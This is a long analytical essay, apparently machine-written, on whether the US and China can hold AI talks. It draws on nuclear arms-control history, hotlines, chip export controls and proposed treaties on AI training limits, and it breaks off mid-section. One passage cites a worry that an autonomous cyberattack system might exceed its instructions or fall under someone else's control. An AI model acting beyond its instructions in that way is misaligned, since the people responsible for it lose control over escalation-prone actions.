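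Most civilian AI doesn't have this problem. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and studying them doesn't reveal where China keeps its missiles. But if Chinese officers explained how their military AI distinguishes a real missile from a decoy, they would help an enemy fool it. Messmer's proposal has the same problem, because China might have to reveal how a system works to correct an American mistake about it.

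One American argument for talks may well persuade a sceptic in Washington, but it could also give a Chinese security official a reason not to take part. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going". Without it, she suggested, Americans would lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (reported in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

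The remaining issue is Taiwan. According to Sputnik, China's embassy in Washington told reporters on 15 October that consultations on arms control were possible if the United States created the right conditions, above all by respecting Beijing's key interests. A day later Mao called disarmament negotiations "impossible", which does not contradict the embassy's statement about consultations. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that China generally resists treating nuclear issues separately from the rest of the relationship.

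A dispute over Taiwan could disrupt AI talks as well as nuclear ones. In 2024, China cited American arms transfers to the island as its reason for ending nuclear talks, yet it still reached an agreement with the United States on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima that November. Taiwan therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why the nuclear talks ended. China may have been looking for a way out of talks it already disliked. Or it may have chosen the nuclear talks because Washington wanted them most, so withholding them would be more effective. If the second explanation is right, China will be more tempted to withhold AI talks as they become more valuable to the United States.

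### What draws the two governments to AI

China's objections to nuclear talks therefore apply only partly to AI. The two governments also have positive reasons to discuss it, and the clearest is that both fear its misuse by third parties. Edelman mentions terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons and hackers who might use it to break into computer systems. Both governments can raise these dangers without accusing each other.

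Mythos, a model released by the American company Anthropic in April 2026, seems to have strengthened this fear in both capitals. Chow reports that it showed unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The following month, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay citing Mythos as a sign of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. They warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises their essay along with others. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Chinese experts with access to the government were thus arguing for talks before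 Trump and Xi agreed to hold them, though their views are not official policy.

Chinese participants in the Track II dialogue add that an accident could look like an attack. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 rounds of the dialogue, held since October 2019 between Brookings and a centre at Tsinghua University. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, thinks accidents and attacks may become harder to tell apart as AI systems become more autonomous, which gives both countries a reason to want quick explanations.

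Beijing also wants to lead in writing the rules. Its white papers of 1995 and 2005 dealt mainly with established subjects such as nuclear weapons and missiles. The 2025 edition added a chapter on "leading international security governance in emerging fields", according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*. In Wu's history, China joined nuclear arms control late, after others had written the rules to suit themselves. China has a chance to help write the rules for AI from the start.

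This ambition makes China willing to talk, but also particular about the terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has argued for exchanges on incident reporting and methods for testing models, so long as they are reciprocal. In her view, China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone. She also wants developing countries to have a say, which fits China's preference for the United Nations but conflicts with the Trump administration's hostility to global governance.

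The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is attractive for the simpler reason that leaders give up almost nothing by making it. The AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that an elected leader who proposed handing the decision to a machine would face a public outcry. It adds that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up consequential decisions, and that China's command system formally reserves such authority for top leaders. Messmer still counts the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden as useful, because it reduced fears about automation and showed that the major powers could agree at all.

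The United States and China have no old quarrels over AI, but the subject could become harder to discuss, as space did. Messmer recalls that space was once an easier subject for the two countries, partly because it carried fewer historic tensions. Then both invested heavily in satellites and modern armies came to depend on them, which made talks about space more strategically important.

### Which topics former officials think are feasible

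In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a survey on which AI topics the US and China could discuss despite the political tension. He surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety work.

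Kimmel gave them twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue and asked them to rate each from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could lead to meaningful progress, given all the ways US-China dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. Among the former officials, only two topics scored above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security flaws in open-source software, which is code anyone can read and reuse. The Track II and AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

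The ranking changed when feasibility and value were considered together. The leading topics were then chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats that AI might enable; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and renewed discussion of nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks the first three ranked high because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align.

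The survey is too small to support fine distinctions. With seven respondents, a two-point change in one person's rating moves the group's average by almost 0.3. Kimmel found the former officials through his own professional contacts, and the other group through contacts and referrals. No Chinese officials took part, so the survey measures what some Americans expect Beijing to accept. The former officials may have rated nuclear risk highly because Xi and Biden had already reached an agreement on it. Still, they have watched many talks with China fail, and their pessimism about ten of the twelve topics is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI in general is an easy subject.

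### AI as a way into nuclear risk

One of the two topics that the former officials thought feasible is partly nuclear. If they are right, AI is more a way to start nuclear talks than a substitute for them. Perry World House proposes something close to this, and China's documents offer some support. The 2025 white paper on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists military AI beside missile defence among the developments that challenge global strategic stability. If talks began with AI, China could raise its concerns about American technology before anyone asked about its warheads.

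China's bureaucracy could make the step easier. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, whereas Washington divides AI among several agencies. But economic officials led the 2026 talks on AI, so the people with nuclear expertise may not be taking part.

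Sun Chenghao, another researcher at the Tsinghua centre, is more doubtful. In his essay for the collection by Xiao and colleagues, he writes that nuclear weapons remain too sensitive for much transparency in the near term, and that deeper cooperation where AI and nuclear weapons meet faces "significant practical constraints". He sees more room for cooperation on non-military subjects. On military ones, he thinks the two governments should build on principles they already share before attempting technical cooperation. For example, they could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the pledge on human control.

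Sun and the former officials may be judging different things. A joint statement about nuclear risk is feasible because the governments have already made one. An exchange about how AI works inside a warning system is harder because it involves the secrets that have kept China away from nuclear talks. Sun does want the two sides to have that exchange eventually. Because he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, he suggests breaking nuclear operations and possible conflicts into steps and identifying the risks of AI at each.

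Experts outside government have already begun to discuss nuclear weapons and AI together. In April 2026 NTI held a private meeting of 25 experts and officials, where Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University spoke about the obstacles to US-China dialogue on both. In September, Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who both took part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, published proposals for safeguards modelled on nuclear practice.

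Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worried that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell. Jiang proposed explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

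Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. With a hotline, the first government could explain that the action was accidental or unauthorised, or say it was still investigating. Baptista and Chen report doubts about whether Chinese officials would answer it in a crisis.

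The hotline would be a confidence-building measure, but the red lines would be a form of arms control because they would restrict how each country could use its weapons. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September. Later that month Xi and Trump agreed to set up an incident channel. The proposals may not have led to that agreement, since Messmer reported in May that the American summit team had already suggested an AI hotline.

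Jiang's least dramatic suggestion was that the two countries agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. Two months later, Bessent said that humans should be "involved" in military decisions, which left the meaning of human control open.

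## The view that AI talks will meet the same obstacles

Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He expects Beijing to see any limit on Chinese AI as a form of arms control, and to resist it as it has resisted nuclear limits. McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term, and he led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden.

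McGuire accepts that both countries want to stop terrorists from building a biological weapon with AI, but he thinks China's leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States. He also doubts that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons is a model for harder agreements. He writes that nuclear use is probably "a class of one", because there is no other military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Six months later, Bessent said that Xi and Trump wanted humans involved in any military decision. If China confirms a pledge that requires its armed forces to give something up, McGuire will have been wrong that nuclear use is the only such case.

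### What the sceptics would do instead

McGuire would still talk to China, but only about safety and only while applying "maximum pressure" through export controls. He rejects two alternatives as gambles: loosening the controls and hoping that China behaves well, or waiting for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Moscow. In spring 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind and would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power that year as American firms. He thinks tighter controls could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply because the United States could detect cheating and retaliate.

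In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose dropping negotiation altogether. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models for hacking ability, weapons-related knowledge and dangerous errors. Each government would then do whatever it thought sensible, without making its own restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the Lima statement in the same way, arguing that both governments already wanted humans in control of nuclear weapons and negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

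McGuire expects China to refuse constraints for now and wants pressure to make them possible later, so MacCarthy and Schonander are not quite right to present him as wanting the dialogue itself to produce them. All three would keep export controls off the agenda, which suits Washington better than Beijing. McGuire reports that Chinese companies and leaders call the controls the biggest constraint on their AI. MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave out Chinese access to American models, so a Chinese official might reasonably ask what China would gain from the talks.

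Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, agrees that a sweeping treaty may be too ambitious. But he warns that a modest agenda, limited to what the two governments can agree on today, may also produce policies that the technology soon makes obsolete.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor after the May summit that he did not see a path to AI talks with China and thought they would probably involve "intellectual property theft". Senator Andy Kim, a fellow Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted to see the details. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's plan.

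NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that once talks have begun, American officials become so attached to the arms control process that they hesitate to confront the other side over violations and keep to agreements it has abandoned. This is a serious objection to a treaty that sets limits, but it matters less for an exchange of testing methods, which contains very little to violate. Blumenthal's objection is harder to answer for such an exchange, because technical experts can steal from each other without breaking any agreement.

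### Why the side that is behind holds out

Suppose two countries consider freezing the computing power they use to train AI when one has ten times as much as the other. The freeze might make both safer, but it would also make the leader's advantage permanent. The country that is behind would do better to catch up before accepting the freeze. The leader may not want a freeze either if it believes its lead is growing, which is consistent with Trump's reluctance to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

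Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this problem to Schelling. Rivals can both gain from cooperating, but each also wants the best possible terms, so one may prefer to wait. McGuire finds a harsher version in Chinese military writing, where leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. These strategists believe that the Soviet Union's concessions to the United States contributed to its decline.

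Kimmel, the former diplomat who surveyed officials about possible AI topics, thinks China's nuclear build-up is the closer parallel to AI. China appears to be racing for nuclear parity when it could be negotiating limits while its arsenal is smaller. He was responding to *Plan A*, a scenario in which the two governments declare their compute and pause AI training by 2029. He warns that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain China's rise. Kimmel favours talks on narrower subjects, so his warning applies to limits on AI and not to discussing it.

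The same reasoning is a problem for McGuire, because if being behind makes a country refuse limits, widening the gap should make it more determined to refuse. McGuire answers that China would by then be frightened enough to change its mind. But the United States has had many times more nuclear weapons than China for decades, and China responded by building more of its own. This fits Wu's account, in which Beijing wants a force that can survive an attack before it discusses anything else. A large American lead in AI might frighten Beijing more than a lead in warheads did, but McGuire cites no case of such pressure bringing China to accept a limit.

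His own account of the Cold War also gives more weight to a shared fright than to one side's lead. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis gave leaders on both sides a sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. The hotline and the test ban followed within a year. Chinese leaders have no comparable experience. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons in 1962, so pressure may also have contributed, but the lead alone had not been enough to produce an agreement.

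### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

Two rivals could save the expense of an arms race by agreeing to the balance of power it would produce anyway. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could solve that problem if a government let them go wherever they liked, but that the inspectors would then see more than whether the government was cheating.

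Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there will be no deal, even when each government is willing to comply.

In the following invented example, monitoring must catch more cheating when a technology advances faster. Suppose that, compared with an open arms race, successful cheating is worth 100 more to a government and keeping the deal is worth 40 more. A secret programme costs 5 and has a 20 per cent chance of success in a year. Trying is therefore worth 15 (20 per cent of 100, minus 5), so the government will be deterred only if trying carries at least a 37.5 per cent risk of losing the 40. Success accounts for 20 percentage points of that risk, because the new weapon soon becomes known and the deal ends. To supply the rest,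 monitoring must catch about 22 per cent of the programmes that have not yet succeeded. If faster progress raises the chance of success to 30 per cent, monitoring must catch about 46 per cent.

If any inspection able to catch more than 35 per cent would also show the rival how to win a war, the two countries can limit the slower technology but not the faster one.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships because spies and newspapers could watch them being built for years. They reached no such agreement on aircraft. A factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so a limit would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because it was weak. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. A country that is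 behind in AI might have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

A refusal can also mislead the other side. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service in the 1990s, when the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors learned. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but according to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

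Coe and Vaynman expect arms limits to be hardest to monitor when a capability is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian technology, and they give cyber weapons as an example. Much of AI also fits that description. They expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state like China than for an open one. But they think the risk is lower when private companies own the sites and no military secrets are nearby, which might favour inspections of commercial data centres.

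McGuire goes further and says that any agreement with China on AI would be "impossible to verify". The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a reason to be cautious about such claims. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow rejected the proposal, and American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Whether engineers can do something similar for AI is a technical question that the theory cannot settle.

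Coe and Vaynman's explanation is also hard to separate from Kimmel's. They credit better satellites for the success of the 1972 missile freeze after an attempt in 1964 had failed. But the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1964 and had overtaken it in land-based launchers by 1972, so it was also no longer the side that was behind. Vaynman's later book adds another possible cause. Leadership changes or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. If she is right, political changes in Beijing or Washington might create an opportunity for limits on AI before the technology changes.

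### Promises and hotlines that failed

The sceptics can also point out that agreements between the two countries have not always worked in practice. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line meant for crises. The PLA did not connect the call. Kimmel, who recounts the episode, fears that a hotline could also go unanswered during a politically sensitive AI incident.

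The equipment was available, so the failure was political. Answering would have meant explaining an embarrassment to Americans who were angry about it. The same could easily happen with AI if one government calls to ask why the other's software is inside its power grid. A call from the government whose software went wrong would be easier to answer, but that government would find it harder to call. War games give another reason for doubt. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, reported that in scenario exercises involving uncrewed military systems, confidence-building measures sometimes looked ineffective once a full-blown crisis had begun.

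In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping its own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The terms used to discuss AI are equally ambiguous. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", a phrase that Kimmel points out can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats.

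The suspension of talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022 is the most worrying precedent for AI. China broke off several military and law enforcement dialogues, as well as talks on climate change. There was a strong case that the climate talks served both countries, and they had nothing to do with Taiwan. People who expect a shared fear of terrorists to protect the AI dialogue are similarly relying on a common interest to keep it going. China did resume the climate talks after Xi and Biden met that November, but the leaders did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until the Woodside summit a year later. If AI talks followed the same pattern, a political crisis might only interrupt them, but the interruption would come when an incident was most likely to cause a misunderstanding.

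### Chip controls as the next Taiwan dispute

China ended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms for Taiwan, which were not on the agenda. Chip controls could end AI talks in the same way. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips would reach China. Data centres anywhere in the world also need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen.

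Chinese officials responded much as they do to arms sales, by accusing Washington of breaking an understanding between the two countries. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule went against the leaders' "important consensus" and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

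In one respect, chip restrictions are a greater danger to talks than arms sales to Taiwan. Chip restrictions directly affect how quickly China can develop AI, whereas arms sales to Taiwan do not change how many warheads it can build. China may conclude that the United States is asking it to cooperate on AI safety while trying to keep it from having AI.

So far, though, China has not repeated what it did in 2024, since Xi still discussed AI with Trump in Shenzhen. That may change when the restrictions begin to hurt. According to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), the affected data centres have 90 days to obtain licences, and officials will review each application separately. The deadline therefore falls in mid-February 2027. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the chip curbs among several threats to the recent improvement in relations.

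Divisions in Washington make the problem harder to manage. Bessent leads on AI with China, but Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department writes the chip rules. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites a CNN report that Bessent challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room in November, amid disagreements within the administration over chip sales. Bessent may be unable to promise Beijing that the next AI meeting won't coincide with another restriction.

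### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Even modest technical exchanges about nuclear weapons had mixed results. The United States shared some methods of preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions with its rivals but withheld others. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, argues that this was partly because some methods are easier to explain than others.

Between 1961 and 1963, the United States shared basic safety methods with the Soviet Union. The best-known technology of this kind is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a weapon. An engineer can understand the principle of a simple lock without seeing the warhead it protects. More advanced safety systems depend on practical knowledge that scientists can pass on only by working together closely, which may reveal how a weapon works. Ding argues that scientists need an established working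 relationship before they can share this safety knowledge without revealing the weapon's design.

American and Russian weapons scientists built such a relationship after the Cold War. The United States shared complex safety technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007 but withheld comparable technology from China in the 1990s. Ding attributes the difference to the depth of technical cooperation, but American relations with Russia were also unusually good in those years, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

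US-China nuclear relations have involved cooperation as well as mistrust. A history published by AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, describes a time when China's nuclear weapons establishment welcomed Americans to its most sensitive facilities. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) that cooperation helped China become a responsible nuclear state. He also thinks Americans exaggerate how much China's weapons programme owed to theft. This weakens Blumenthal's case, but the risk remains for AI, where McGuire accuses Beijing of smuggling chips and using "distillation", in which developers copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

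A list of dangerous AI abilities to test for resembles the simple lock, because one government can send it to the other in a document. Teaching someone to draw out a model's hidden abilities is more like sharing the advanced systems, because it requires experts to work closely together. It might also reveal weaknesses in the teacher's own models or help the student build a more capable model.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that Washington may be safer discussing incident reporting or procedures for managing risk than cooperating on technical work. MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese experts to compare testing and control techniques now. RAND's approach would reveal less, but RAND also concludes from the nuclear locks that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. If the two governments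 avoid technical subjects for too long, their experts may not know each other well enough to help when one side urgently needs it.

### Judging the talks as confidence-building

Lonergan replies to this kind of scepticism that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, so it makes little sense to judge them as failed or weak arms control. She would judge them by whether they reduce opacity and make accidental escalation less likely. China itself acknowledged that danger in a 2021 position paper, which warned of military AI "deepening" strategic miscalculation.

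This is a good answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem because a government that reports an incident chooses what to reveal, so it can reduce a misunderstanding without admitting inspectors. According to INSS's *To Prevent a Great Power War* (2026), Tom Lynch, a researcher at the US National Defense University, similarly thinks that in the wider US-China relationship the preconditions for arms control are absent but modest confidence-building measures are possible soon.

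Lonergan's reply answers the evidence from 2023 less well, because the telephone line that China ignored was itself a confidence-building measure. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) suggest a partial remedy in *Before the first AI crisis*, where they call for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who exchange minor reports every month may be more likely to answer a serious one.

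The first good evidence against the sceptics would be one government sending the other a report that embarrassed the sender, and getting a useful reply, while the two were quarrelling over something else. The dialogue would also have to survive the February chip deadline and the next large arms sale to Taiwan. If China sent technical experts who discussed testing while their government was still protesting about chips, McGuire's reading of the 2024 Geneva meeting would look less convincing, and MacCarthy and Schonander's complaint that the delegations were mismatched would look like the better explanation.

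None of that would refute the argument about limits, which would fail only if China accepted a restriction that set it back while it was still behind, or the United States accepted one while it was ahead. Blumenthal's fear is the hardest to disprove, because successful theft may look the same as no theft.

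## Whether nuclear treaties are a model for AI: the two sides

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed a limit on how powerful an AI model its companies may train. Researchers outside government have, borrowing heavily from nuclear treaties. The most detailed proposal is a full draft agreement published in November 2025 by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Of three other proposals, two take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as their main inspiration, and one combines non-proliferation with a version of nuclear deterrence. The proposals differ most in whom they would restrain. MIRI's draft would stop the United States and China from training models as large as those they train today, while the non-proliferation measures in the other three would keep advanced AI, or the means to build it, from others.

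### A draft treaty against artificial superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to delay AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until developers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" far more broadly.) They think such a system could plausibly cause human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance would justify a halt.

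The main limit is on training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to open its code and data to inspectors, use only approved methods and wait for written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Below 10²², anyone could train freely.

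The ban starts well below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train anything larger.

A second limit would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. At half its theoretical speed, a 16-chip cluster needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody using a cluster small enough to go unmonitored could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

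That calculation holds only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the small cluster could train it in a week. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips and better ways of making them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so tracking many of them is conceivable. But it admits that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach unnoticed.

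Any country could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could change the rules only by consensus, and each could veto decisions made by the technical staff. Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips. If any country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, any member could respond with "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

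Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus. Its two founding members, China and the United States, have the most to hide, and under the current draft either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and, as a last resort, on protective actions, which do not need the council's approval in advance.

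Leaving would be difficult on paper, because a member would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. But it is hard to see who would make the United States or China do that.

Most of these clauses have a model in an earlier treaty, and the draft's commentary identifies it.

| Clause in the draft | Main precedent |
|---|---|
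| Preamble and general promise (Article I) | The NPT's preamble and Article I |
| Numerical cap on training (Article IV) | The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons |
| Register of chip locations (Article V) | START I (1991), under which Washington and Moscow exchanged the locations of their strategic arms |
| Monitoring of chip factories (Article VI) | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites |
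| No interference with satellites and other national technical means (Article X) | The 1972 treaty on missile defences |
| Short-notice inspections, disputes and withdrawal (Articles X, XI and XV) | The Chemical Weapons Convention |

Scher and colleagues cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty mainly as an example of leaving out what monitors cannot detect, in its case underground tests. Yet the cap on training is closer in structure to a test ban than to the NPT. It forbids the same activity to every member, including the two strongest, whereas the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to the rest. Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows a clause is feasible, not that it would be effective for AI.

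Each government would have reason to object. The team acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead. China would regain access to foreign AI chips, because sales between members would normally go ahead. But the council would have to agree to each sale of chip-making equipment, so the United States could block it, and the research ban would cover improvements in manufacturing. China would have to stop trying to catch up in chips while still behind, and it has refused a limit of that kind on its nuclear weapons. Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is a further difficulty. Under the draft, Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

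The team concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist and sketches a way to build up to one in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange the locations of data centres and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only in the third stage. The incident channel that Xi and Trump agreed to in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but neither government has offered to share data-centre locations or give notice of training runs.

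### Three proposals that borrow from non-proliferation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. The agreement would copy Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which puts restrictions on exporting nuclear material to states that do not meet IAEA safeguards. Its members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet the AI agency's standards.

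Those standards would mostly concern training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold in MIRI's ban. Companies would have to assess the risks before such a run, protect the finished model from theft and submit it to independent tests. A run could go ahead if regulators thought it safe enough. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would introduce the chip agreement in four steps: a registry of advanced chips, random audits of the companies that handle them, security features on the chips and a refusal to supply chips to countries outside the agency. The registry could begin with reports from only six companies.

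Belfield expects the agency to start as a group of American allies, without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at export controls and allied fears of espionage. China could qualify for chips later by meeting the standards. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, this looked more generous than existing policy, which he described as cutting off all of China's access to advanced chips. Washington has since approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies without asking China to join anything, so the proposal now looks less generous. Belfield also admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and could be criticized, as the NPT often is, for unfairly dividing the world into countries that may have a technology and countries that may not.

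Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, defend that division as necessary for an agreement that great powers might accept. Under their "NPT+", a small club of states keeps the most advanced AI from spreading, its members agree on norms for using it, and everyone else receives something in return, such as access to the club's models over the internet. Each member keeps wide freedom to build what it likes, so members can monitor one another and hold one another to account far less than under MIRI's draft.

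They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This lack of precedent counts heavily against MIRI's position. They argue that non-proliferation combined with norms of use is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong record for such technologies. But they do not commit to it for AI, which may spread too easily. They conclude that it is too early to choose between NPT+, limits backed by verification, and an international body that alone controls the most advanced systems.

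NPT+ would do little to slow a race between the United States and China, because both would be in the club. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) deal with that race separately in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their main idea comes from nuclear deterrence. They expect each power to hold back because the other could sabotage any AI project that threatened its survival, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They have little faith in a voluntary halt, since a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They reserve non-proliferation for "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states.

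It has three parts. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and track where they go, much as they do with enriched uranium. Companies would protect their models' weights well enough to stop terrorists and insiders from stealing them, but the three writers consider it unrealistic to stop a superpower's spies. Companies would also build safeguards into their public models and check the identity of customers who want to use dangerous abilities. Governments would agree never to allow the release of open weights for a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

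China has a clear reason to cooperate with much of this, because it has no interest in helping terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such cooperation to American help in securing Russian nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. The rule on open weights would be more contentious. Chinese companies rely more on open models than American companies do, so the rule would probably hurt them more.

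### The case against the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, reject the nuclear model. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they base their argument on three differences between AI and nuclear technology.

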